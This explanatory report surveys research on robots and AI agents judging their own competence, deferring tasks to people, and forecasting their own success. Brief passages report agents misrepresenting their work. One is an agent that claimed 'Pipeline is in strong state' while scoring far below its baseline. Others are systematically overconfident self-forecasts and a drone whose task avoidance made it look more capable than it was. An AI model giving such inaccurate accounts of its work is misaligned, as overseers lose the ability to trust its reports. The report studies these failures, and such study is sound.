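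If the person agrees and then never steps in, the expected cost of supervision falls to 2. The robot can then propose opening the door alone, which would reduce that cost to 0. In the driving experiment, the simulated person let the car act alone once the chance of an override was below 15 per cent, and the robot's estimate is now 10 per cent.

The last row shows a door that the person knows the robot cannot manage. Asking is now a worse choice than handing over, so the robot leaves the door to the person straight away. Asking is worthwhile only if the chance of approval is above about 38 per cent.

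### Simulated streets and simulated people

Basich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated campus, where a delivery robot had to handle doors and road crossings. On its first run of a fixed delivery, the robot asked for approval for 46 per cent of its actions. By the 150th run it no longer asked for approval, leaving 12.5 per cent of actions to the person and doing the rest alone. It needed about 275 responses to reach the best level of autonomy in almost all the places it still visited. With random deliveries, it needed about 375 to do so across the whole campus. These responses came from help that the robot needed anyway, so the person did no extra work to train it.

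In the journal article, a simulated car drove around a map of Amherst, Massachusetts. Simulated people followed fixed rules about when to step in, but some responded at random up to 20 per cent of the time. The car reached the best level in every situation it could encounter, although the most erratic person had to respond about twice as often. It also learned to avoid streets where it would need a lot of help, such as those with many pedestrians.

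The rules made the learning problem easier than it might be in practice, because the best level was always either complete human control or complete independence. The car used the middle levels while it learned, but the experiment never tested whether it could recognise a manoeuvre that always needed approval or supervision.

A real person's responses may also depend on things the robot does not consider. If a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, a sensible supervisor will approve only the push doors. A robot that does not distinguish the two will see approvals and disapprovals with no apparent pattern. Suppose half the doors are push doors and half are pull doors. At the costs above, the best single rule for all doors is to work under supervision, with the person stepping in at every pull door, at an average cost of 6. If the robot could tell the doors apart, it would open the push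 doors without supervision and hand the pull doors over to the person, at an average cost of 5.

*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot a way to find the missing feature. The robot looks for situations where it has many responses but still cannot predict the next one. It then searches its sensor data for features that correlate with the responses but are not yet used in planning. Finally, it trains a new predictor with the most promising feature and keeps the feature if predictions improve on data it had set aside.

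In one simulated building, each door's colour corresponded exactly to its size, but the simulated person cared only about size and whether the door opened by pushing or pulling. The robot still added only features that the person used. It reached the best level almost everywhere with random deliveries, but with a single fixed delivery it never found the missing feature for road crossings, because it used only one crossing and had nothing to compare it with.

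The search also depends on the robot's sensors. A robot that cannot detect black ice cannot add it to its model, though it may learn to hand over control on a stretch of pavement where its supervisor often takes over. Basich and colleagues consider this an advantage because the robot can stay within a limit even when its model doesn't include the cause.

### What people permit and what the robot can do

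The reason for a limit matters when the limit is wrong. In one example from the journal article, a self-driving car waits behind a parked truck while another car approaches. Waiting is safe, but a queue has formed behind the car, and the driver takes over under social pressure. The system learns that it needs help there, even though nothing was wrong with its driving. Calling this "competence" makes it sound as if the system has learned about its ability, when it has learned about its authority.

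Trusting the robot too much is the more dangerous mistake, because the robot learns from people's responses but does not use the results of its actions to correct its model of what those actions achieve. Basich and colleagues assume that this model is accurate wherever the person lets the robot act alone, and that the person knows the robot well enough to stop it from attempting anything it cannot do. A supervisor who overestimates the robot and lets it carry glassware it is likely to drop violates the second assumption. If the model also underestimates that risk, each approval makes the robot more likely to carry the next glass.

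A robot working alone at level 3 also receives no approvals or overrides to correct its estimates, so they would not change if its gripper became worn. The convergence result does not cover this case because it requires the person's responses to stabilize, which Basich and colleagues expect only if the robot's abilities stay the same. Occasional supervised checks would help, but they would use some of the human time that the method is meant to save.

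Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, criticise the earlier model for assuming one consistent operator who can always rescue the robot. They give the example of a robot that must cross ice to reach its most valuable destination. An expert operator can guide it across but an apprentice cannot, and each is on duty half of the time. The earlier model averages the two into one operator who succeeds about half of the time, so it sends the robot to a less valuable destination even when the expert is available.

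Their extended model records who is on duty and whether that person is busy, tired or poorly connected. In a simulated task where a drone photographed four places, the extended model eventually chose the best level in every situation, while the earlier one did so in 78 per cent. In a separate comparison, where both models already had information on how operators would respond, the extended model scored 188 and the earlier one 116 after subtracting a penalty for human help. Before the penalty, the extended model scored lower, at 213 to 260. Its penalty was only 24, compared with 144 for the earlier model, so the size of its advantage depends on how heavily the scoring penalises use of an operator's time.

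The extended model also assumes that the robot always knows the operators' state. A computer can easily record that an operator is on another call, but tiredness is harder to detect. The drone's "competence" can also rise when an operator becomes busy, because asking for help then carries a higher penalty or is impossible, even though the drone is no better at photography. A supervisor who wants to know how likely the drone is to succeed needs a different measure.

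### A forecast from simulated runs

Proficiency self-assessment is closer to that measure. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams*, define it as a robot's ability to predict, estimate or measure how well it can perform a task in a given setting. One version of it is "machine self-confidence", a set of calculated indicators. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide these indicators into five:

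- the outcomes the robot can expect
- how well its planning program solves the problem
- how well its model and data fit the world
- how well its goal matches what the user wants
- its past experience with similar tasks

The 2025 revision of the paper gives worked-out methods for only the first two. The other three, including the check on the model that any forecast depends on, are still proposals.

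*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested a forecast of outcomes with human participants. A simulated robot had to cross a grid with obstacles, debris and craters. It lost 1 point for each move, gained 100 for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a crater, which ended the task. Debris pushed the robot into a random neighbouring square, so the same plan could succeed in one run and fail in another.

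Before each task, the robot ran its plan 100 times in simulation and recorded the scores. It then compared the scores above a threshold with those below it, accounting for both their frequency and their size. A user would normally choose the threshold, but in the study it was always zero. The robot converted the result into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", and displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

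The same label can correspond to different chances of success, depending on the stakes. Suppose that a successful run scores 80 and a failed one −110. If 58 of 100 runs succeed, the gains of 4,640 nearly balance the losses of 4,620, and the label would be "fair". If the penalty for failure were larger, the robot would need a higher success rate to earn the same label. A supervisor who knows the stakes still cannot recover the probability of success from the label.

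### What operators did with the forecast

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive, or abort the task, and could switch control at any time. They saw only the obstacles near the robot and the areas it had already explored. They started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 if it failed, 3 if they aborted it, and a tenth of a point for each manual move.

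Every participant did some tasks with a forecast and some without. Some participants got forecasts from the simulated runs, while others got labels the computer picked at random. The robot also drove well for some participants and badly for others. In the bad version, it made half of its choices at random.

Participants failed significantly less often with genuine forecasts than with none. They also aborted more tasks, which accounts for part of the fall in failures. Under the bonus rules, aborting was better than letting the robot drive only if the robot's chance of failure was above 60 per cent. Conlon and colleagues do not report how many of the extra aborts met this condition. The statistical test treated 904 tasks as independent, although each participant did about eight, which makes the result look more certain than it was.

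Participants also changed who was driving. Conlon and colleagues measured this as

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / total moves

A task in which the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10 scores 0.5. Participants gave the robot significantly more control when it reported "good" or "very good" confidence than when it reported "bad" or "very bad". Operators should do this when the forecast is accurate, but participants also tended to follow the random labels. The display did not help them distinguish a robot that could assess itself from one that could not.

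Genuine forecasts did not significantly raise people's ratings of the robot's reliability or capability, whereas good driving raised both by about one standard deviation. People can sensibly use a forecast without trusting the robot more, especially when it predicts poor performance. However, a later paper, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), reports increased trust, better performance and better-informed choices about when to let the robot drive.

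The forecasts for the badly driving robots have a further problem. The paper describes the simulated runs as using the robot's intended plan and doesn't mention the random moves. If the simulations left those moves out, even the "genuine" forecasts were based on better driving than the robot actually did.

### When the model is wrong

More simulated runs do not correct this kind of error. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 simulated runs. The standard error of that estimate is about 3 percentage points, and with 10,000 runs it would shrink to 0.3. Now suppose one site in five has soft sand, which the model leaves out, and the robot succeeds there only half the time. Its true success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82 per cent. Extra runs would make the robot more certain of the wrong figure. In the illustration at the start of this report, delegating was worthwhile only above 84 per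 cent, so this error would lead to delegating when it was not worthwhile.

The average also doesn't show that the forecast fails on the sand, where a supervisor most needs a warning. The forecast is 40 points too high there. It is accurate at the four ordinary sites, but a supervisor would probably have delegated at those anyway.

A robot can sometimes detect during a task that its model doesn't match what it observes. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that uses a fast statistical test to compare its observations with its model's predictions. If the difference is large enough, the robot reassesses its chances of success. For example, if the model predicts a speed of one metre per second and the robot reaches only half that, the forecast it made before setting off is probably out of date. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment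 to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024) applies the idea to deciding when a robot and its operator should change the level of autonomy during a task.

The new forecast still needs a model that fits the new conditions. If the robot detects only that it is moving slowly, it cannot determine whether it is crossing a short patch of sand or has a failing motor, which require different predictions. It can at least report that its earlier forecast no longer holds, which may be enough to prompt the operator to investigate.

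Another approach is to assess the robot's forecast of its own performance. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich trained a second program to estimate whether that forecast was right. They tested it on simulated navigation and on a robot arm handling objects. The program matched existing methods at calibrating the forecasts. It was also very good at separating correct forecasts from incorrect ones, even when the forecasts themselves were much worse at separating successes from failures.

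The second program, however, has to learn from examples, so its judgement may also be unreliable in conditions unlike those it trained on. Monitoring during the task depends less on those examples, but it helps only if problems can be detected early enough. Sand slows a robot before it gets stuck, which leaves time to warn the operator. But if a robot fails to detect the edge of a crater, it will already have fallen in by the time its observations differ from its model.

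## Who should hand over the task, the person or the machine?

In Conlon's experiments, the robot gave a forecast and the person decided who would drive. A machine that can estimate its own chances of success could also make that decision, keeping the cases it expects to get right and giving the rest to a person. Researchers have compared the two arrangements mainly in image classification, where every case has a known answer.

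### A hundred photographs

The best-known comparison is by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. In 2018 they paid 449 online workers to label 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible labels for each. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, then among the best image-recognition networks. An earlier version of the paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), gives the full figures.

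One group worked alone. Members of a second group could give any image to the AI, whose answer then counted as theirs. They knew its overall accuracy but did not see its answers. In a third arrangement, the AI used a score for each image as an estimate of its chance of being right, and it passed to people every image that scored below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone.

| Arrangement | Images labelled correctly |
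|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People can delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI can delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect division (either one is right) | 89.9% |

Letting people delegate to the AI produced no statistically significant gain, and they would have done better to give it every task. When the AI delegated to people, its accuracy rose ten points, and only 3 of the 146 people it worked with lowered it.

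The third arrangement, however, was only simulated. Its participants labelled all 100 images by themselves, and Fügener and colleagues worked out afterwards which answers a joint system would have used, so nobody had to work through a series of only the images that the AI had found too hard.

### Why people delegated badly

People might delegate badly because they lack a good strategy, dislike relying on AI, or don't know which images they will get wrong. To separate these explanations, Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 453 people rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to keep only the images rated 4. For another group, the system applied this rule automatically.

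The advice raised the share of images that people delegated from 13 to 34 per cent, so they were willing to use the AI. Accuracy rose from 74.8 to 76.7 per cent, which was not a significant change. Enforcing the rule brought it to 77.5 per cent, about what the AI achieved alone. People consistently delegated the images they felt unsure about, but among images that fewer than 70 per cent of people could label correctly, their average certainty hardly changed with difficulty.

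Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked metaknowledge, or knowledge of what they know. In a later experiment, telling people the correct answer and the AI's answer after each image did not improve their accuracy or change how much they delegated.

Their certainty ratings were still informative overall. In the group without advice, people were right on 43 per cent of the images they kept with a rating of 1, and 87 per cent of those with a rating of 4. If the people under the enforced rule were also right on 87 per cent of the images they kept, the AI must have been right on only 59 per cent of those it received. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two groups, but it suggests that the gain was small partly because the AI also struggled with many of the images people found hard.

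### An AI that knows its partner's strengths

The only information Fügener's AI had about people was their average accuracy. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues added a second network that predicted whether a person would label a particular image correctly. The system handed an image to a person if this network was more confident than the one that labelled images.

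In the experiment, 196 people each labelled 20 images that visual noise had made harder to recognise. Two groups received images the AI had handed over, but only one of these groups was told so. A third group received a random selection from the whole test set.

The two groups that received images passed on by the AI labelled 84.5 and 83.7 per cent of them correctly, compared with 67.1 per cent in the third group. The AI would have labelled only 60 per cent of the images it passed on correctly. Combining its answers with those of the informed group raised accuracy to 80.0 per cent, from 75.8 per cent for the AI alone. These figures imply that the AI passed on about 17 per cent of the images.

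The two groups that received images passed on by the AI were also more satisfied, averaging 3.65 and 3.62 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.35 for the third group. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the gains in performance and satisfaction to greater self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do the task. A simpler explanation is that the groups saw different images. The AI had picked images that suited people, so they could be expected to do well and feel capable, and one of the three satisfaction questions asked about the person's own performance. The questionnaire measured self-efficacy after the task, so good performance could have raised it. Being told about the delegation made no detectable difference, though the session lasted only about ten minutes.

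### Learning to defer

Hemmer's system is an example of learning to defer, in which a model learns when to pass a case to someone else. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, developed the idea from rejection learning. A model trained by rejection learning can decline a case for a fixed penalty, so it considers only its own uncertainty. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the loss that the other decision-maker would incur on that case:

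total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × person's loss]

Here *s* is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it keeps it. The loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss. Training adjusts the model's predictions and its choices of *s* to minimise the total, with the person's behaviour held fixed.

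When the model is in use, it doesn't have the correct answer, so it has to predict whether it or the person will do better. One version uses the details of the case and the model's own prediction to calculate a probability of handing the case over, and hands it over if that probability is above 0.5.

An example based on one from Madras and colleagues, with invented numbers, shows the difference from rejection learning. A model and a doctor assess two patients for melanoma, a skin cancer. Both are less reliable when the mole has no pigment, especially the doctor.

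| Patient | Model's probability for the correct diagnosis | Doctor's probability | Model's loss | Doctor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pigmented mole | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.223 | 0.051 |
| 2. Unpigmented mole | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.511 | 0.693 |

A model that rejects cases when its confidence is below 0.7 keeps patient 1 and hands patient 2 to the doctor, for a total loss of 0.916. Keeping both patients gives a lower loss of 0.734. Learning to defer hands over only patient 1 and lowers the loss to 0.562. The model has higher confidence on patient 1, but the doctor would do even better on that case and would do worse than the model on patient 2.

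The objective can also include a penalty for using the person's time. If the penalty is 0.2 per case handed over, it exceeds the 0.172 saved by handing over patient 1, so the model keeps both patients.

By the same reasoning, if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should hand the doctor fewer of that group's cases, even when the model is uncertain. Madras and colleagues found that models that defer could make the combined system more accurate and fairer, but they tested this with simulated decision-makers.

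Such a model is hard to train because *s* is either 0 or 1, so a small change to the model usually leaves *s* unchanged and doesn't show which direction would improve it. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proposed a substitute loss that is easier to minimise. They proved it consistent, meaning that with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, minimising it leads to the best rule for the original objective. If all errors count equally, that rule is to hand a case to the person when they are more likely than the model to get it right. The method needs only samples of the expert's decisions.

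### What has changed since

The accuracies in these experiments are now out of date. Fügener's AI mislabelled 23 of 100 everyday photographs, and Hemmer's benefited from passing images to people because it would have labelled only 60 per cent of them correctly. A newer model that could label 90 per cent of those images correctly should keep them. It still makes sense to compare the person and the machine case by case, but the cases worth passing on change with each new model.

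Recent theory has moved beyond a single expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that minimising many of the earlier substitute losses is not guaranteed to find a perfect division of the cases, even if the model could learn one. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) considers several experts under a budget, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers a changing pool of experts. That brings the theory closer to workplaces like the one Mahmud and colleagues described, where an expert and an apprentice take turns on duty.

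Experiments with people now include agents that do part of a job. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports field experiments in which an agent could edit text, select images and write to its human partner. It argues that delegation amplifies both the benefits and the drawbacks of working with AI, depending on whether the task suits the AI's abilities. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) review 133 studies in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* and describe a third arrangement, co-delegation, in which people and agents hand tasks to each other. They consider it a promising research subject now that agents can negotiate in ordinary language.

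More capable AI has not made people better at judging the results of delegation. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) asked people before a task how comfortable they were with delegating. Those who were more comfortable finished much more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), but their output was no more valid or complete. The reported statistics imply only about 20 participants, so the study could have missed a modest link between comfort and quality.

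### Judging what an agent can do and what it is after

A person who delegates also needs an accurate mental model of the agent. Castelfranchi and Falcone had argued that trust rests on beliefs about both competence and willingness. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, tested a similar idea with 400 people and a simulated drone. They used "intention" to mean the drone's priorities, such as how much risk it would take to reach more targets.

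The drone was either capable or weak, and either bold or cautious. A capable drone always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded about two-thirds of the time in a thunderstorm. A weak one succeeded about two-thirds of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. In each of five search missions, participants either let the drone choose between two locations or gave up points to choose for it, and then saw the result. They then did mapping and firefighting missions without seeing any results. Half of them believed that another player was choosing the locations.

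The main analysis used the 200 people who knew they were dealing with a robot. They could generally tell capable drones from weak ones and bold drones from cautious ones. They also carried these two judgements from one task to another separately. Their ratings of the drone's capability changed less between searching and mapping, which both required photography, than between searching and firefighting. Their ratings of its intention changed less between searching and firefighting, which both involved a choice about risk.

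People's judgements of the drone's capability and intention each helped to predict whether they delegated, as did the part of their overall trust that these judgements did not explain. The effect of intention depended on the person's own preference. Among people who preferred the riskier option, going from no agreement to full agreement that the drone favoured risk multiplied the estimated odds of delegating by about nine. Among the others, it cut the odds to about a sixth. In the mapping missions, the preference was for accuracy over coverage rather than for risk. A single trust score predicted decisions less well than the full model, so raising general trust may not improve delegation.

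Participants often misjudged the weak but cautious drone because it chose easier missions and so succeeded more often. Among those who thought another player was in charge, 52.5 per cent classed the drone as highly capable and cautious, and only 25 per cent classed it correctly. An agent that avoids difficult tasks can look more capable than it is, and people may find this out only when they give it a task it cannot avoid.

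### Choosing the right demonstration

People's understanding of an agent can also become outdated when the agent changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with 280 people and an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then chose, from a set of already trained agents, the one that best matched the corrections so far and proposed it as a replacement, though it was not always an improvement.

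Three groups of participants saw the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw the agents on the board where the participants had made their corrections, another on a random board, and the third on a board chosen to maximize the difference between the agents' scores. A control group saw no comparison and got the new agent automatically. At the end, all participants decided whether to play the next game themselves or let the agent play, with a bonus that depended on the score.

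The high-contrast boards helped most when the update was harmful. In these cases, people who saw them chose the better agent 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for people who saw the familiar board. They also ended up with better agents, which scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the control group. The familiar board was better for judging performance on that board alone, and people thought it showed most clearly how their feedback had changed the agent.

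The evidence about delegation is weaker. People who had seen high-contrast boards let the agent play more often than the random-board group (p = 0.02), but the differences from the familiar-board group (p = 0.068) and the control group (p = 0.078) were not significant, even with one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. The high-contrast group may also have delegated more because its agents were better. The comparison within each group is more telling. In the high-contrast group, people who delegated had better agents than those who did not, while the other groups showed no such difference.

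To choose a high-contrast board, the system needed a rule for scoring the agents' behaviour. This game provided one, but a system with an incorrect model of what its user valued could choose a demonstration that made a harmful update look good.

### What people still practise and answer for

Fügener's and Hemmer's results favour letting the machine allocate the work. One objection is that a machine that does this also determines which skills people keep up and which decisions they can answer for. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement "comes with a loss of human control", though they hope it will spare people the boring images.

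Bainbridge's observation that skill fades without practice applies here too. Suppose an AI gets 80 per cent of routine cases right and a person gets 78 per cent. The AI keeps them all, and after a year without practice the person's accuracy falls to 65 per cent. A new comparison would favour the AI by 15 points instead of 2, and the AI's own allocation would have caused most of that gap. Fügener's sessions lasted about an hour and Hemmer's ten minutes, so neither experiment could detect such a decline.

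Hemmer's figures imply that the AI mislabelled about 21 per cent of the images it kept, and that these accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the team's errors. A person who received only the images the AI passed on would never have seen most of the mistakes and could hardly be held accountable for them.

One remedy is to give people a random sample of the cases the AI would otherwise keep. In Hemmer's experiment, passing on a random tenth of those images and using people's answers would have lowered the team's accuracy from 80.0 to about 78.7 per cent, by a rough calculation, which is still better than the AI alone. Using people's answers only as a check would avoid this drop but still take their time. Learning to defer would not lead to this sampling by itself, because its objective includes only the losses on current cases, not the benefits of practice or oversight.

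Accuracy also doesn't measure whether people want to give up the work. Hemmer and colleagues note that employees who find a task meaningful may resent an AI that takes it away. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites evidence that people feel less ownership of text an AI has written for them, and suggests that delegating an activity can make it less valuable to them even when the result is good.

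These objections are stronger against letting the machine set the rules than against letting it allocate individual cases. A supervisor could decide which kinds of case must always go to a person and how many others to sample, and leave the rest to the machine. The sample would also show whether people's skills were fading. They might not notice this themselves if they judge their own ability as poorly as Fügener's participants did.

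## Language-model agents: predicting success and passing tasks on

The Munich drone agent planned with a list of its abilities that engineers had written. A language model has no such list, because its abilities come from training and even its developers find out what they are by testing. Developers also have to test how accurately the model predicts its own success, by asking it how likely it is to succeed at a task, letting it try, and comparing the forecast with the result. Many of these tests now involve language-model agents, which work through a task in steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

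### Three ways to score a forecast

Researchers mostly use three measures, all of which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts towards an agent's predictability:

- For the expected calibration error, they sort forecasts into bands of similar confidence and find the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each band. The error is the average gap, with larger bands counting for more. Zero is perfect.
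- The Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Zero is perfect, and a forecast of 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.
- AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guesswork scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

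In an invented example, three agents each attempt ten tasks and solve five.

| Agent's forecasts | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50% for every task | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B: 90% for the five it solves, 80% for the five it fails | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1 |
| C: 80% for five tasks, of which it solves four, and 20% for five, of which it solves one | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

Agent A is another example of how perfectly calibrated forecasts can be no help in choosing tasks, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also points out. Agent B has the worst Brier score, but a supervisor who has seen its record can avoid all failures by delegating only the tasks it rates at 90 per cent. The supervisor can use past results to correct forecasts that are consistently too high, but no correction can make A's forecasts informative.

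### Forecasts before the work starts

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models could predict their success on tasks. They gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short programming problems and asked them to forecast their success before attempting each one. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell solvable from unsolvable problems better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence also shrank as the models became more capable.

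A much stronger model made the same mistake on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it judged it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling, with a probability for each. The researchers later excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the wording was faulty. The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved nine.

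The agent's forecasts of success averaged 62 per cent, but it succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50 per cent every time. The forecasts still tended to be higher for the conjectures it solved, with an AUROC of 0.71. The 17 conjectures it rated at 75 per cent or more included four of the nine it solved, whereas picking 17 at random would have found about two. A mathematician could therefore use the forecasts to decide where to start, but not to estimate how many proofs to expect.

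The way the model chose the problems probably made its overconfidence look worse. A forecaster that errs in both directions and keeps only the problems that look promising will disproportionately keep those whose difficulty it underestimated. A supervisor who delegates only the tasks an agent is confident about selects tasks the same way, so the bias also matters in practice.

### Forecasts during and after the work

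An agent's forecasts should improve once it has started a task, because it has more information. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. One copy of a model did the work and another copy forecast the result. The second copy had only the task and the existing code before the work, and it also had the finished change afterwards.

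| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Same, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Same, when told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

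For all three models, showing the finished change made the forecasts slightly worse at separating successes from failures, though the differences are too small to be significant with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts from how hard the task was. Telling the second copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but for GPT it lowered the forecasts on good and bad work about equally. Rescaling GPT's ordinary forecasts to fit the results gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search.

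Forecasts made partway through a task were little help. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three-quarters, and it fell slightly more on tasks that the working copy went on to solve. A supervisor who stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have stopped tasks that were going to succeed as well as those that were going to fail.

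In Barkan and colleagues' experiment with longer software tasks, the working agent itself made a forecast after every tool use. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, and of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The difference may come from who was forecasting, because an agent in the middle of a task has been justifying its own approach. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which an agent working on a machine-learning problem wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was meant to improve.

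Results are more encouraging for web research, but only at the final step. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models with publicly available weights answer difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the final step, but halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the statistical signals they tried exceeded 0.60. On one set of questions, the agents switched to a new line of search at least once in 87 per cent of attempts. Confidence in a line of search that the agent later drops does little to predict whether its final answer is correct. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low.

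Their final forecasts may have worked better than those on software tasks because a research agent can check a candidate answer against the clues in the question, while a software agent can't see the tests its change has to pass.

### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether experience helps. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. The model could decline, and it saw the result of every contract it accepted. Half the contracts were within its ability, so

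average profit = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable ones accepted)

Accepting everything earns nothing, and so does declining everything. A perfect judge of its own ability would average 50 cents.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept far fewer contracts, and by the fifth it accepted about half, which is the right number. Its profits rose even though its AUROC did not, because it already had some ability to rank contracts and was now turning more of them down. GPT-4.1 got the same feedback and the same instruction to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence, but it went on accepting about as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero.

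Every model continued to forecast a success rate above 50 per cent. The models' decisions were roughly consistent with their forecasts, so the forecasts were the main problem. The contracts were also easier to sort than most real work, because Barkan and colleagues drew them from problems that the original models had either all solved or all failed.

Training can build in the lesson more permanently. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks described in text. At each step the agent stated its confidence *c* that it would eventually succeed. Part of its reward was

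1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Honest forecasts earn the most on average. If the true chance is 20 per cent, stating 20 per cent earns an expected 0.84, while stating 50 per cent earns 0.75.

Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from a drop in the agent's average confidence, from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent, which was more accurate because the agent usually fails. The agent also became better at recognising hard tasks from the first step, with AUROC rising from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. It did not become better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such forecasts could therefore help a supervisor decide which tasks to delegate, but not when to interrupt an attempt.

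### Declining to answer and declining a task

For factual questions, a model can simply say that it does not know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, created a test of 6,000 questions to measure how often models do so. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

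In late 2026 the lowest rate was 4 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got the most questions right, 79 per cent, and had the best net score (right answers minus wrong ones), 67. It must therefore have answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 per cent it did not get right.

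The rate measures a model's restraint in answering rather than its knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent, and a model that never answered would score zero. The rate also doesn't show how often a given answer is wrong. Fable was wrong on roughly 13 per cent of the questions it tried to answer.

A model that knows when to withhold an answer may still misjudge which tasks it can finish. Kaddour and colleagues separate "do I know?" from "can I succeed?". Knowing depends on what the model has stored, while success also depends on what happens during the task. An agent can look up a missing fact or recover from a mistake, but it can also fail because a tool breaks or a hidden test covers a case it never considered.

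The consequences also differ. Someone who gets no answer can immediately look elsewhere, but when an agent declines a task, the work still has to be done. An agent that fails halfway may leave files or accounts in a worse state than before. An agent can also start a task and stop after learning more, or pass the task on.

### MetaCogAgent: agents that pass tasks on

*MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026) describes a system in which agents rate themselves before each task and reassign the task if the rating is too low. Its three agents specialise in reasoning, retrieval and coding. All are copies of GPT-4, an old model by 2026, with different instructions. A dispatcher assigns tasks to the agents in turn, regardless of what the tasks involve.

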